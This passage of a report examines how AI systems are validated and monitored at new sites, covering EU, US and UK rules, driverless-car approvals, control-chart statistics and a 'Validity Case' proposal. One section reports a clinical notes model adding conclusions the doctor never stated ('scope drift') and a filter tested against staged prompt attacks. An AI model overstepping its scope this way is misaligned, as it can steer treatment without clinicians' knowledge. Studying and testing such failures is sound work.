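The Commission's *Article 15* also requires suppliers to state their system's accuracy in its instructions, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. The article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a separate figure for each place. A clinic in Lisbon could therefore read a correct figure that was measured mostly on patients in Berlin.

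None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed the dates in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which attributes part of the burden on companies to late technical standards. By October, only one of those standards had been published, on quality management.

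### American guidance and device law

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Its measure 2.5 calls for evidence that a system is valid and reliable, and for a record of the limits on its "generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed". Mukundan and colleagues point out that the accompanying playbook also recommends a response when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. But a supplier can document a limit by writing "tested only in English", and the framework doesn't stop it from then selling the system in Kenya.

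American law requires a device supplier to return to the FDA for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. EyeArt's supplier therefore needed a new study to add a third camera, but it does not need one to add a clinic that uses an approved camera, as long as the clinic's patients fall within the intended use.

The FDA can also approve software changes in advance. The supplier submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the tests each one must pass and the risks. If an update passes those tests, the supplier can release it without asking again, as long as the intended use stays the same. A plan can include different adjustments for different sites, so a supplier could get approval for a method of setting local cutoffs instead of seeking approval for each clinic.

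### Driverless cars

California's legal definition of a car's operational design domain includes the geographic area, so a new city needs approval even if the roads and weather are familiar. Waymo had to apply to two agencies to add San Diego, Sacramento and other areas. The Department of Motor Vehicles approved the larger area and a new vehicle model on 21 November 2025. Two months later, Waymo asked the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, to approve an updated passenger safety plan (*Advice Letter Summary Form*, 2026). Anyone could protest within 20 days, and the commission's staff would decide whether to approve the plan.

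The updates Waymo listed for the commission included a way for riders to honk the horn, a replacement when a trip is interrupted, and new information on training for emergency crews. None of these depends on how well the cars drive in San Diego. On driving, Waymo cited its crash record in the places it already served and promised to validate its cars in each new area. The Department of Motor Vehicles may have seen more evidence, but a resident who wanted to protest would have had little local data.

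American carmakers certify their own vehicles at the federal level, while in Europe an authority has to approve a model before it goes on sale. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) examined two sets of approval rules. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a driver to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers cars that need no driver. Both require freedom from unreasonable risk, which means no more risk than from "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

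This is a stricter comparison than Waymo's crash benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it doesn't get easier to meet in a city where people drive badly. However, Nolte and colleagues found that neither regulation defines risk or safety, so a manufacturer and a regulator could disagree about what to measure. Countries that apply a UN regulation generally recognise each other's approvals, so a car may not need a new approval in each country, although it still has to obey local traffic rules.

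The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, based on "careful and competent human drivers". The government authorises vehicles, and a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. A company that expanded from London to Leeds would need consent from a second authority. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

### How monitoring detects a decline

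If nobody tests a service at each new site, a drop in performance can only be found during use. The Commission's *Article 72* will require suppliers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data on their systems. The Commission's template for monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

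A useful log records the site, equipment and software version for each case, the result, whether a person overruled it and, where possible, the correct answer. Some problems can be detected without correct answers. Suppose a clinic photographs 400 people a month and usually about 20 of the images (5%) are unreadable. That number varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4. A control chart plots each month's count against a limit, commonly three standard deviations above the average, here about 33. If a dirty lens doubles the share of unreadable images, the count has an 86% chance of exceeding the limit in the first month.

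A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. If 40 of the 400 people have the disease and the system catches 87% of them, it misses about 5 a month, and the chart raises an alarm at 12 misses. If sensitivity falls to 77%, the system misses about 9 a month, but the chance of 12 or more misses in any month is only 19%. The alarm would take about five months on average, even if an expert re-examined every patient.

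A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, can often detect such a decline sooner because it adds up small excesses over several months:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of misses in month t, and k is a number between the normal level and the level that would worry the clinic. The alarm sounds when the total S passes a chosen limit. Suppose k is 7, the limit is 6, and the system misses 9, 8 and 11 cases in three months. The total is 2, then 3, then 7, so the alarm sounds in the third month, although no single month reached 12. A lower limit would detect problems earlier but cause more false alarms.

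False alarms become more common as a service expands. With the simple chart, a clinic where nothing is wrong has about a 0.4% chance of an alarm each month. A supplier that monitors 50 such clinics would see at least one false alarm in about one month out of six. If it raises the limits in response, it will be slower to notice a clinic with a real problem.

### When the answers are missing

These examples assume that the clinic knows how many cases the system missed, but usually the clinic examines only the people the system flagged. If an expert re-examines a random tenth of the people the system cleared, the clinic will find about one miss every two months before the fall in sensitivity and about one a month after it. Telling these two rates apart could take years. The clinic could speed this up by re-examining more of the people whose scores were just below the cutoff, but it would still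 need a random sample to find cases the system scored very low.

Small groups cause the same problem. If one in 20 of the clinic's true cases comes from people over 80, the clinic sees two such cases a month. The system could miss half of them without much effect on the overall chart. The supplier can pool results for this group from many clinics, but then it may not notice a fault that affects only one clinic.

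Some outcomes take years to learn, such as whether a person develops liver cancer within three years. Others remain unknown, as in Moga, where the team reached fewer than half of the people it referred. If the sickest patients are the most likely to see a specialist, the known results will make the system's referrals look more accurate than they are. Treatment can instead make a system look less accurate. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a log may record a correct alert as a false alarm.

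While clinics wait for patients' outcomes, they can track changes in patients' ages, image quality and the share of people flagged. But these measures don't show whether the software is accurate. The share flagged may rise because the software has got worse or because more of the patients are ill. It can also stay level while the software flags the wrong people.

### What suppliers disclose

Buyers of AI agents get very little safety evidence. The 2025 AI Agent Index, released in February 2026, examined 30 widely used agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. A firm in a new country can't reweight results it hasn't seen. Some suppliers may have run tests without publishing them, but a buyer can't distinguish these suppliers from those that ran none.

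Waymo discloses more. It publishes crash data, and in November 2025 it announced the results of audits of its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, which it had hired the German testing company TÜV SÜD to carry out. An audit like this can establish that a company has sound procedures and follows them, which outsiders could not otherwise know, but not how often its service will fail in a new city. The remote assistant's later mistake about a school bus in Austin shows why an audit of procedures can't replace data on how often staff make mistakes, though it doesn't show that the audit was wrong.

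The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has obtained a different kind of disclosure through AI Airlock, a programme in which suppliers test how the rules might apply to their products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) collects studies that participants did and wrote up themselves, so it is not an independent audit or official policy.

One participant, TORTUS, makes software that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes, which a clinician must check. TORTUS tested a filter designed to remove hallucinations, or invented content. In simulated consultations, the filter cut the share of text passages with hallucinations from 2.2% to 0.3%, a reduction of 86%. In real consultations, it cut the share from 2.9% to 1.3%, a reduction of 55%. Based on the simulated reduction, TORTUS would have expected only about 0.4% to remain in real consultations. A second filter,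 which blocks instructions outside the product's purpose, worked well against staged attacks but made little difference in real use, probably because clinicians rarely attack the software.

TORTUS also describes how a product can go beyond its scope without anyone deciding that it should. A language model meant only to write notes might add a conclusion that the doctor never stated, and so start to influence treatment. The company calls this "scope drift" and reports that there is no established way to detect it. Its product is in the lowest class of British medical devices, for which suppliers certify themselves and no approved body checks their monitoring. A rule that requires a new assessment when the intended purpose changes won't help if the software does something else while its purpose on paper stays the same.

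### The Validity Case

To connect evidence more closely to use, Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution prepare a "Validity Case" that states each claim it bases on a system's output and gives the evidence for it. This table applies their seven questions to a hypothetical clinic in Kilimanjaro that wants to use an eye-screening system already tested in London.

| Question | What the clinic might answer |
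|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | People the system clears can wait a year for their next screening |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Photographs show retinopathy, though experts disagree about some mild cases |
| What could undermine the inference? | A cataract may hide the disease |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | It may not, because London had different cameras and less severe disease |
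| What reliance is justified? | The system may refer people, but a human grader checks those it clears |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named person at the supplier and another at the clinic |
| When must reliance change? | After a new model, a new patient group or a new routine |

An assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reword or withdraw it. If the claim makes sense but lacks evidence, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution stops relying on it and reconsiders past decisions. The clinic in the table would probably get the third finding. It could start screening while it collected the local evidence it needs before it can clear people without a human check.

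The proposal is particularly useful when the tested group differs from the intended one in ways that accuracy figures don't show. In Mukundan and colleagues' example, an employer wants to reject job applicants automatically, using a model that predicts who will stay for a year. The model did well on past employees, but the company never hired most of the kinds of people it used to reject, so nobody knows how long they would have stayed. Managers also read a low score as a sign of laziness, which the model never measured. The assessor would make the employer drop the claim about laziness and would not allow automatic rejection until there was evidence about applicants.

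Mukundan and colleagues sensibly divide responsibility between the supplier and the deployer. The supplier provides evidence of what the system can do and where it fails, and the deployer must justify using it locally. An independent assessor is needed when mistakes would be severe or either party has a reason to be lenient. Their proposal also includes limits built into the software and staff procedures, since a warning in a technical document may not change what anyone does.

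The scheme is untested, and Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors might reach different findings on the same evidence. They also warn that a completed template "provides no assurance" by itself. The scheme could become mere paperwork if, for example, a small clinic copied the supplier's answers into the form.

### Is a test at every site worth the delay?

Local evidence has a cost, since people may go without a useful service while a clinic gathers it. Suppose a test takes t months and the service would prevent B cases of serious harm a month. There is a chance q that the site has a hidden problem which the test would find. That problem would cause H cases of harm a month, and monitoring would take d months to detect it. The test is worth the delay if:

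q × H × d > B × t

In a made-up example, eye screening would prevent one case of serious sight loss a month in a region that has no screening, and testing the service first would take three months. That delay would allow three preventable cases. There is also a 20% chance that the service has a problem that would cause two cases a month. If monitoring would take a year to find the problem, skipping the test would cause 0.2 × 2 × 12 = 4.8 cases on average, so the test is worthwhile. If monitoring would find it in three months, skipping the test would cause only 1.2 cases on average, so it is better to open without the test and monitor closely.

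The delay also does much less harm where people already have care. In London, human graders can keep screening patients while the software runs silently alongside them, so B is close to zero and there is little reason to skip the test. A rural district without graders would lose more by waiting, but it is also likely to have weaker monitoring, which makes d larger. Its best option may be to open with a small number of patients and have an outside expert check a large share of those the system clears.

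These numbers are hard to know in advance, and suppliers benefit from a low estimate of q. Results from earlier sites help check the estimates. If a supplier has opened in 30 similar clinics and local tests found a serious problem in six, 20% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next one. If the tests found none, the rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. A supplier can make this argument only if it tested the early sites properly and published the failures as well as the successes.
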